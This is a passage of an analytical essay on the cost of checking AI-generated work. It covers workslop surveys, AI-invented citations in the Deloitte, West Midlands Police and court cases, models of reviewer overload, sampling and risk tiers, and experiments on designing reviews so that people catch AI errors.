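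*AI Debt* is a conceptual paper that relies on other people's evidence. The best-known attempt to measure the cost is a survey of 1,150 US desk workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance a task.

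Of the workers surveyed, 40% said they had received low-quality AI-generated work ("workslop") in the previous month. Fortune (2025) reported that just under half of it came from colleagues at the recipient's level, 18% from the recipient's direct reports, and 16% from managers. Senior staff therefore can't solve the problem just by being stricter with their subordinates.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that each incident took up one hour and 56 minutes of the recipient's time. It estimates that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees $9 million a year, based on $186 a month for each of the 40% of employees affected.

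Much of that time would have been spent on the work anyway. AB magazine, an accountancy publication, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than the work would have taken if the sender had not used AI. On that basis, the extra cost is about a sixth of the total, or roughly $1.5 million. The calculation also leaves out any time the senders saved, so even the smaller figure does not measure the net loss.

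Respondents estimated the hours from memory. After reading an unflattering description of this kind of work, they had to recall incidents from the past month, decide whether AI had produced the work, and judge how long it took to deal with. Kellerman also co-authored the fatigue study, so the two surveys do not come from entirely separate teams. The surveys are reasonable evidence that recipients resent such work, but weak evidence of how much time they lose to it.

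### Three failures that outsiders could see

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000.

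Deloitte's staff could have caught the invented works by looking each one up before delivering the report, and the department could have done the same before accepting it. Instead, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, caught them. He knew the field and did not recognise a book that the report attributed to a colleague.

We can only infer why the earlier readers missed them. The department could use the report without the references, and a reader who finds a conclusion sensible has little reason to check its footnotes. The first version also did not mention AI, so officials had no particular warning to look for invented sources. The department said that the corrections did not affect the recommendations, which is only partly reassuring because it suggests that the recommendations had not really depended on those sources.

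Before a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025, West Midlands Police gave the local safety advisory group an intelligence assessment that supported a ban on visiting fans. The assessment referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. The group barred the fans.

The person who compiled the assessment, a supervisor or a member of the advisory group could have checked the match against a fixture list in about a minute. But the invented match was one detail in a document that supported a ban, and the police inspectorate later found that confirmation bias had affected the force's work. People who already expect a conclusion are less likely to check a fact that supports it.

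The force also struggled to explain the error. Its chief constable first told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from an internet search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The assessment had evidently reached decision-makers without a record of where each fact came from, so nobody who received it could tell which facts most needed checking.

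Opposing parties in court have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and judges publish what they find. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 12 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company.

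This is an increase of about five cases a day, although some of the additions may be older decisions. The database covers only cases in which a court has dealt with invented material, according to a note reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, so it does not measure how often lawyers file such material. Its total depends on how closely opponents and judges look as well as on how many false citations there are. Charlotin has an interest in the subject because he also offers an automated reference checker, but readers can look up the decisions themselves.

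Two entries from November 2025 in Charlotin's database involve errors that take different checks to catch. In a Canadian case, a lawyer relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act", which the tribunal found did not exist. A quick search would have exposed the error. According to the database, a lawyer in a British immigration case cited one invented case and misrepresented four real ones. A search would confirm that those four exist, so someone had to read them to find the misrepresentations.

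The lawyer who drafts a filing can make both checks, as can any colleague who reviews it before it goes to court. When neither does, the checking falls to the opponent and the judge. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses, so ignorance of the danger is no longer a sufficient explanation. A more likely reason is that an invented citation looks exactly like a real one, and a lawyer in a hurry sees nothing that seems to need checking.

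All three failures involved facts that an outsider could look up. A report that uses real sources but compares them badly may never cause a scandal, so well-known cases probably make AI's errors look easier to check than they are.

### Warning signs

An organisation can look for signs of overload before a failure becomes public. Each sign in the table can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Basis | Harmless explanation |
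|---|---|---|
| **Approvals faster than reading speed** | Inferred | The reviewer had already read the document, or had to check only part of it |
| **Falling numbers of corrections** | Measured in software, but without a direct link to missed errors | The AI system improved |
| **Growing queues for thorough review** | Measured at one company | A busy period or an absent specialist |
| **Errors found by outsiders** | Inferred from public failures | More outsiders are looking |

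A full review of a report takes at least as long as reading it. A 50-page report with 500 words a page takes 100 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the log shows that a reviewer opened it at 10:00 and approved it at 10:10, they almost certainly did not read it all in that time. None of the studies above compared approvals with reading speed. The nearest evidence is the large number of agent-written changes that developers merged within a minute, nearly all of them from one product.

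A slow approval does not prove that the reviewer was careful, because most of the time may have been spent waiting for the review to start. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code in the first seven months of 2025. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yet comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

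Over the same tenths, the share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the share that approved the code rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became used to approving agents' work while their workload grew. They point out that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

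But this comparison doesn't rule out that the agents had improved, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. They also found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most cut back most on comments, but this is partly to be expected, since approving a change requires less explanation than rejecting it.

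The wording of review comments is a poor warning sign of a decline in checking. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined 10,104 comments from the same group of reviewers and found no steady decline in the comments' vocabulary, technical detail or practical usefulness. The reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as specific as before. A manager who reads a few thoughtful recent comments could therefore miss a fall in the amount of checking.

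A seeded-error test can show whether corrections are falling because the AI system has improved or because reviewers are missing more.

The useful measure of a review queue is how long fully reviewed work waits. The average wait across all work can fall simply because more of it bypasses the reviewers, as happened at the company that doubled its output.

Errors that outsiders find are the strongest sign that checking fell short in an individual case, because each one certainly got past the reviewers. They also set an upper limit on the detection rate. If reviewers found 20 errors in a year's reports and clients later found five more in the same reports, the reviewers caught at most 80%, and less if some errors remain undiscovered. But if no outsider reads a department's reports closely, this limit would be 100% however poor the reviewing was.

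## Choosing what people should check

A purchasing department with 40 hours of checking to do and 30 hours of competent reviewers' time has to leave some of it undone. If managers don't choose what to leave, each reviewer will choose alone, often just before a deadline. An organisation can combine any of these options:

| Option | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk tiers** | Reviewers spend most time where an error would cost most | Someone may put a dangerous item in the low tier |
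| **Random sampling** | Shows how often all the work is wrong, including work nobody suspected | Errors outside the sample stay in place |
| **Checking only flagged items** | Reviewers find many errors per hour if the flags are good | Nobody sees the errors that have no flag |
| **Producing less** | Reviewers can check everything that remains | Some useful work does not get done |
| **Not using AI for the task** | Avoids checks that take longer than the work itself | Gives up AI's speed, and people make errors too |

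### When a busy reviewer should skip a draft

Bartolucci and Vivo extend their queueing model to a reviewer who glances at each draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and then decides whether to check it. Vague citations, missing calculations and an unfamiliar type of task all suggest a higher risk. The reviewer does best to skip any draft whose risk is below a threshold:

π* = θ ÷ (κ × K)

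- π* (pi star) is the error risk below which a check is not worth the time.
- θ (theta) is the cost of an hour of reviewer time, including the delay to other work. It rises as the queue grows.
- κ (kappa) is the reviewer's skill at checking. If κ is 2, half an hour of checking removes about 63% of the risk and an hour removes about 86%.
- K is the cost of an error that escapes, in the same units as θ.

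The formula compares the cost of the first moments of checking with the expected loss they prevent. If a draft has an error risk of π, checking it for r hours costs θ × r and leaves an expected loss of K × π × e^(−κr). At the start of the check, the expected loss falls at a rate of κ × K × π per hour. Unless that rate is higher than θ, the reviewer should spend the time on something else.

Suppose κ is 2 and K is 10. The threshold for checking a draft is then 5% in a quiet week, when θ is 1, and 20% in a busy week, when θ is 4. A draft with a 15% risk would get a 33-minute check in the quiet week and none in the busy one. A draft with a 40% risk would get 62 minutes in the quiet week and 21 in the busy one.

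The reviewer stops checking a draft when its remaining risk falls to the threshold, because further checking is no longer worthwhile. The draft that started with a 40% risk therefore leaves review with a 5% risk in the quiet week and a 20% risk in the busy week.

The reviewer in this calculation has no automation bias, estimates every risk correctly, and still skips more drafts when the queue is long. Overload alone can therefore explain skipped checks, and a course on automation bias would not reduce the skipping that overload causes. Bias can lead to more skipped checks, for example if fluent writing makes a 30% risk look like 10%. One way to separate the two causes is to lighten the load for a few weeks and see whether the reviewers resume the checks they had been skipping.

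Busy periods may also bring riskier work, such as when unusual contracts all come up for renewal at the end of a quarter. Risky drafts take longer to check, which lengthens the queue and makes reviewer time scarcer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculated examples, a shift towards riskier drafts triples the threshold, from about 11% to 33%.

The threshold is only useful if the reviewer can estimate the risk. Past error rates for the same type of task are a better starting point for that estimate than a glance at the answer, because people who had only the text of an answer to judge by doubted wrong answers barely more than right ones.

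### Sorting work into risk tiers

By the same formula, a check is most valuable when an error is likely, when it would do serious damage, and when a reviewer could find it quickly. Risk tiers should depend on these three factors.

Suppose a briefing on a major contract has a 2% risk of an error that would cause 200 hours of rework, and a briefing on office stationery has a 20% risk of an error that would cause four hours. The expected losses are 4 hours and 0.8 hours respectively, so reviewers should check the contract briefing first, even though it is less likely to be wrong. A reviewer who considered only the likelihood of an error would start with the stationery briefing.

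The purchasing department could divide its 40 weekly briefings like this:

- Ten briefings on the largest contracts get 90 minutes each, or 15 hours in total.
- Twenty briefings on medium-sized contracts get 30 minutes each, or ten hours, for the price, the renewal date and the terms for leaving.
- Two of the ten briefings on the smallest contracts, chosen at random, get an hour each.

This takes 27 of the 30 available hours, which leaves a little slack for busier weeks. The random checks in the bottom tier are meant to show whether the department has put dangerous work there.

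Reading every briefing to assign its tier would use up the time the tiers are supposed to save. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito makes this point about institutions such as patent offices and proposes estimating the review load from features that anyone can count. A patent application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 cited references needs far more of an examiner's time than one with three claims and ten pages. A purchasing department could also use the contract's value, the length of the notice period and the number of sources to estimate how much review a briefing needs.

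A fixed rule is also easy to exploit once people know it. If contracts below $50,000 are not checked, a manager in a hurry may split a larger one in two. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some inspections random where someone might exploit a predictable threshold.

### What a random sample can establish

An organisation that checks 299 randomly chosen briefings and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its briefings are wrong. If 1% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, a sample of n items with no errors supports an error rate below about 3 ÷ n at the same confidence level.

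That conclusion holds only if reviewers find every error in the sample. If they find only 60%, the clean sample shows that the errors they can find occur in fewer than 1% of briefings. The true rate could be as high as 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. To support a true rate below 1%, these reviewers would need 498 clean briefings instead of 299. The detection rate is also an estimate, and if it were 50%, the limit from 299 clean briefings would be 2%.

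Finding a single error in 299 also raises the upper limit on the error rate, to about 1.6% if reviewers are perfect and 2.6% if they find 60% of errors.

At an hour each, 299 checks would take up all of the purchasing department's checking time for ten weeks. The department could spread them over a year at about six a week, but if it changed its AI system halfway through, the sample would mix the error rates of two systems.

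A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one category. If only 30 of the 299 briefings concerned major contracts, finding no errors would support only the conclusion that the error rate for those briefings is below about 10%. The department would need to sample briefings on major contracts more heavily and report their error rate separately.

Random sampling is the best way to learn how often briefings are wrong, because it covers those that looked safe as well as those that looked doubtful. But it corrects few errors, since checking 15% of the briefings will on average find at most 15% of the errors. The rest will reach the people who act on the briefings.

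### When human review adds errors

Even with unlimited time, checking everything is not always the safest policy, because reviewers sometimes turn correct work into wrong work. Suppose 4% of an AI system's briefings are wrong. Reviewers fix half of those but spoil 3% of the correct ones:

Errors after review = 4% × 0.5 + 96% × 0.03 = 2% + 2.9% = 4.9%

Review has made the briefings worse. With these reviewers, it helps only if more than about 5.7% of the briefings are wrong to begin with. If the AI system improves until only 1% are wrong, the same review raises the error rate to about 3.5%.

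This is an argument for directing reviewers to the work most likely to be wrong. Suppose software flags briefings with a missing source or a price list more than a year old, and that it flags 60% of wrong briefings and 5% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 briefings, 40 of which are wrong.

| Policy | Briefings checked | Wrong briefings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Check nothing** | 0 | 40 |
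| **Check everything** | 1,000 | 49 |
| **Check only flagged briefings** | 72 | 29 |

A third of the flagged briefings are wrong, so reviewers are much more likely to find an error there and much less likely to spoil a correct briefing. But 16 of the 29 remaining errors are in unflagged briefings, which no reviewer will check, so relying on flags alone risks omission errors. Checking an occasional random sample of the unflagged briefings would show whether an important type of error is going unflagged.

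The 3% of correct briefings that reviewers spoil matters as much as the flags. A reviewer who has to cite a source before changing a figure will probably spoil fewer correct ones. If the reviewers in this example spoiled only 0.5% of correct briefings, checking everything would reduce the error rate from 4% to about 2.5%. A reviewer who doubts a sound briefing and sends it back for another look wastes time, but this causes an error only if someone then changes it for the worse.

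### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments have repeatedly found that adding a person to a capable AI system can lower accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

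Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. When the AI was better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations.

One team of researchers used the same experimental design for two tasks and found that people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on the other. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying bird photographs, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but their analysis did not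 test it.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, as a reviewer does. But few of the experiments used generative AI, and most involved choosing between fixed options, so the pattern might not hold for newer systems.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, which provided 1,955 results. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included the AI's performance alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

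People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of their automated process, and the peer-reviewed studies they included tend to test older AI systems. Better AI would probably outperform people more often, and the 2024 analysis found losses in those cases.

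Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* provides counter-evidence from medicine. It describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made different errors that cancelled out. Pooling several opinions is very different from asking one tired reviewer to approve or overrule a model's output. It is also expensive, so it suits a few major decisions better than 40 weekly briefings.

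A purchasing department should give people the parts of the work they know more about than the AI system does. A buyer who remembers that a supplier missed three deliveries last winter can add that to a briefing, but is unlikely to improve its arithmetic.

### Why unchecked use can be profitable

An organisation can also leave work unchecked because someone else will bear the losses from any errors. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu develop this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result.

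The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying depends on experts:

Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

An organisation automates a task when AI costs less than human labour. It verifies the result only if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. These two conditions divide tasks into four groups, which the paper calls zones.

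| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power makes many tasks cheap to automate at once, but experts take years to gain experience, so Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone to grow. They also expect organisations to replace full checks with samples and automated tests, because the number of experts cannot grow as fast as AI output.

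Whether an organisation uses unchecked work depends on how much of the damage it has to pay for. Suppose a consultancy sells AI-written briefings, and 5% contain an error that costs the client $10,000. A $100 check would find 80% of these errors, preventing an average loss of $400 per briefing. If the consultancy had to pay for all of the client's losses, it would make the check. If it had to pay for only 10%, the check would save it $40 and cost $100. A rival that skipped the check could also charge $100 less. Checking would pay for itself only if the consultancy bore at least a quarter of the loss. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, bearing a smaller share of the loss is the same as lowering K, which raises the threshold for checking.

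The paper's logic is sound, but its conclusion depends on several assumptions. For example, its equations assume that only work people can verify adds to output. But a correct briefing helps a purchasing manager whether or not anyone has checked it, so leaving accurate, low-stakes work unchecked can be good for everyone involved.

The formula for verification also makes some checks look harder than they are. A purchasing manager may need eight months to discover that a contract was a mistake, but a reviewer can compare the quoted price with the supplier's price list today. The paper does cover easy cases, such as mathematical proofs, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. The long delay is a more realistic obstacle to checking advice on a merger, because no document available today can show whether the merger will succeed.

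A company that acts on its own briefings bears most of the losses from errors in them, so it has a reason to check them, although the department that saves time by not checking may not be the one that bears the losses. This incentive is weaker for work that an organisation sells or publishes, because more of the losses fall on others. Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government suggests that the penalty for unchecked work can be real but limited.

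The paper also assumes that an AI checker will tend to share the blind spots of the system it checks, but does not measure how much their errors overlap. If the overlap is small, cheap automated checks could move many tasks out of the runaway risk zone.

The software company that doubled its output fits part of the argument, since far more of its changes went unreviewed. But developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so the company showed no clear sign of the damage the model predicts.

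In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports that Catalini advises companies to expand automation only as fast as they can trust it. The paper expresses this as a limit on the risk from unverified work. In a simplified example, if 4% of a department's unchecked briefings are wrong and it will tolerate two undetected errors a month, it can use 50 unchecked briefings a month. If its reviewers can check another 75, it should produce no more than 125 in total. The real limit would be lower because reviewers also miss some errors.

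### Limiting the amount of work that arrives

Unlike adding reviewers, limiting volume slows the growth of the load. When the purchasing department's load grew by 30% a year, its six spare hours lasted about ten months. Suppose that growth comes from 25% more briefings a year and 4% more time for each one. If the department freezes the number of briefings, the load will grow by only 4% a year, and the same six hours will last for nearly six years.

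Naito proposes such limits for institutions that anyone can submit work to. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Under Naito's proposal, an institution would score each submission by its countable features and cap the total load it admits for review. People could exceed the cap by waiting, and the wait would be tied to their identity so that they could not pass it to someone else.

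In Naito's simulations, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone. But Naito assumed the input ranges instead of measuring them, and the advantage disappeared in most simulations if the limit's effect on load faded within about six years. Naito also acknowledges ethical drawbacks, including delays for people with urgent submissions and a heavier burden on those least able to wait.

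arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, already uses a simpler limit. Since 1 October 2026, it has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The 40,363 submissions arXiv received in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

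Submissions still rose, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 for October. One likely reason is that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. Large collaborations can therefore have different co-authors submit, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. The cap also does not limit how many people submit.

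One month of data is too little to judge the policy, since submissions might have risen faster without it. October was also a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. But arXiv did not get the drop in submissions that its moderators needed.

The cap also affects careful researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has set the flow of papers by its volunteer moderators' time rather than by how much research people are doing, and notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. Some unfairness of this kind is hard to avoid, because a limit that ignores content saves reviewers' time only if nobody has to judge whether a third paper is better than the first two.

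Another approach is to penalise people who submit unchecked work. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension from arXiv if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. This gives authors a reason to check their work, but mainly for errors that are easy to spot, since a weak argument with real references would probably go unpunished.

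A company has a much easier problem than arXiv because it decides how much its own AI systems produce. It can limit the number of briefings to what its staff have time to check. If the purchasing department has 30 hours a week for checking, needs an hour per briefing and keeps a fifth of the time in reserve, it should commission about 24 briefings a week. The company could ask everyone who requests a briefing to name the decision it will inform, and refuse the request if there is none. It could also count the checking hours against the department that makes the request, so that the department considers them before asking for another briefing.

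These controls work only if managers want less output. The software company that doubled its code changes had set that target itself, without adding enough reviewers to match.

### Keeping some tasks away from AI

Some work is quicker without AI once the organisation counts the time spent on checking and rework. Suppose a specialist takes three hours to write a briefing on a joint venture. Checking an AI draft takes two hours, and in one draft in ten the check misses an error that causes 15 hours of rework. The AI-assisted briefing then takes 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.5 hours on average, half an hour longer than the specialist takes to write one. A fair comparison would also include rework caused by the specialist's own mistakes. If that averages more than half an hour per briefing, using the AI draft is quicker.

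The reviewer usually has to repeat most of the work to check a task like this. If judging a recommendation means reading all eleven source documents and forming a view of the supplier, the AI's draft saves little more than typing. AI may still help with a part that is easy to check, such as listing every renewal date with a link to the clause it came from.

Bartolucci and Vivo find that when tasks are all alike, the average wait is shortest if a team uses AI for all of them or none, provided the team can keep up either way. Using AI for only some tasks makes sense when the tasks differ. The purchasing department might use AI for routine renewals, where errors do little harm and prices are easy to look up, and leave unusual contracts to its specialists. As AI systems improve, the department should repeat the comparison, because a task that was quicker by hand last year may not be now.

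## Designing a check that finds errors

The way an organisation sets up a review partly determines whether the reviewer spends the time rereading a briefing that sounds right or checking the few facts that would change the decision. The setup includes what the reviewer does before opening the document, what the software displays beside it, and where the reviewer looks things up.

Suppose a company that makes coffee machines for restaurants is considering Poland, and an AI system has written a ten-page briefing that recommends opening a sales subsidiary there. According to the briefing, the Polish market grew from €80 million in 2021 to €126 million in 2025, or 12% a year, and at that rate will reach €222 million in 2030. With a 5% share, the company would sell about €11.1 million a year, more than the €10 million the subsidiary needs to break even.

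The briefing contains three errors. The 5% share comes from a survey of restaurant owners that does not exist. The €80 million is the size of the market in 2019, not 2021. The briefing compares setting up a subsidiary with buying a local competitor, but leaves out selling through a distributor, which the company already does in two other countries. The reviewer does not know about any of these errors and has sixty minutes to check the briefing.

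### Writing down a view first

Before opening the briefing, the reviewer could spend five minutes listing the ways to enter a new country and what would have to be true for each to succeed. This is a form of cognitive forcing. A reviewer who has written "distributor" on the list will probably notice that the briefing doesn't mention one.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied cognitive forcing, which doctors had already used in checklists and diagnostic pauses, to AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the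 advice, or had to click a button to see it.

The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **All questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing steps reduced that loss by 19 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also used good advice less. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one. The three forcing steps did not differ detectably, so the experiment does not show that writing an answer first works better than a short wait.

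Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such steps may have made automation bias worse.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most similar to reviewing a briefing, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and draft, and planted errors in three. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

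People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who asked "what if", but neither group differed clearly from people who did no exercise. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the result for the assumptions group reversed, and its odds of judging the work accurately were less than half those of the group with no exercise. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer any of these exercises.

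None of these experiments tested whether a list written in advance helps people notice a missing option. The argument for the five minutes is mainly logical, since a reviewer cannot find the distributor by checking statements in a briefing that never mentions it. The list should contain options and conditions rather than a conclusion, because a reviewer who has already reached one may start defending it.

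### Confidence scores and warning lights

Some software displays how confident the AI system is in its answer. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one of the ordinary versions did this whenever the system was unsure, but people did no better than with the explanation alone. A single score for a ten-page briefing would be even less useful, because it wouldn't show which claim to check.

Qazi and colleagues tested a stronger signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. The 72 AI-trained physicians each assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light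 signal for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registration, three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange meant it was higher but less than 100%. Green meant all three ratings were 100%.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered the average score by about 14 points, so the cues may have recovered around half of such a loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, it was about 15 points in those cases.

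This is good evidence that a cue at the moment of decision can help professionals, but the true gain could be very small. The trial combined two cues, so it does not show whether the accuracy figure, the light or both produced the gain. No group worked without AI, and the average across all six cases does not show whether the cues also made physicians reject some good recommendations.

The trial also leaves open what happens when the light is wrong. The researchers planted the errors, and AI models may detect planted errors more easily than ones they would make themselves. One of the three models that rated the recommendations had also supplied them. If all three make the same mistake, the light will be green when the physician most needs a warning. The registration includes a plan to compare results by colour, but the overall score combines results across colours.

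A traffic-light rating that misses many errors could be worse than no rating. Suppose reviewers find 60% of errors without ratings. With ratings, they find 80% of the errors marked red or orange but only 20% of those marked green. If the ratings mark half of all errors red or orange, reviewers will find only 50% of errors. With these figures, ratings help only if they mark more than two thirds of errors red or orange.

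In the coffee-machine briefing, the invented survey could easily get a green light if the models checked only whether it sounded plausible. The company could show only warnings, but reviewers might then treat no warning as approval. The students in Skitka's study made a similar mistake when their cockpit aid did not announce an event.

### Explanations that are quick to check

The briefing also explains its recommendation. The explanation helps the reviewer if it saves enough work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze. An AI system suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went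 through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, where following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow also reduced over-reliance more, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

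An improvement in accuracy after explanations are added does not prove that people are checking. Fok and Weld point out that explanations tend to make people trust an AI system whether or not it is right. This extra trust lowers accuracy if the system is less accurate than the person, but raises it if the system is more accurate, even when nobody checks.

Longer explanations can also overload users. Ziadeh and Knoche describe overloaded users who either deferred to the system or stopped using it. They note that explanations raised users' confidence in some studies and their doubts in another. An organisation should therefore test an explanation on its own reviewers.

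In the briefing, a page on why Polish restaurants are ready to change suppliers is hard to check, because judging it would take almost as much research as writing it. A better explanation would be a single line with the two market figures, their years, the growth formula and a link to the source table, which the reviewer could check in a few minutes. The company can ask the AI system to provide such a line for every figure used in the recommendation.

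### Links to sources and checks outside the chat

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured the effects of explanations and source links separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI assistant. Each answer came with an explanation, source links, both or neither. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

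| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| **AI wrong** | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links alone gave the best protection against wrong answers. With these figures, showing both links and explanations would produce more correct answers overall if the assistant were right more than about 57% of the time. But a reviewer's job is to find the remaining errors, which is a reason to look at the sources before the explanation.

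When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people answered correctly 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. An ordinary read-through can therefore catch some errors if the text contains a contradiction, but the coffee-machine briefing doesn't contain one.

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When participants did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). When the assistant was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even they usually answered wrong when the assistant did, although all the sources were real and most were accurate and relevant.

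Links can mislead people who don't open them by making an answer look better supported than it is. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with no links, one link or five links. Some people received relevant links, and others random links from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers more when they had links, even random ones, although relevant links raised trust more. People checked the links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

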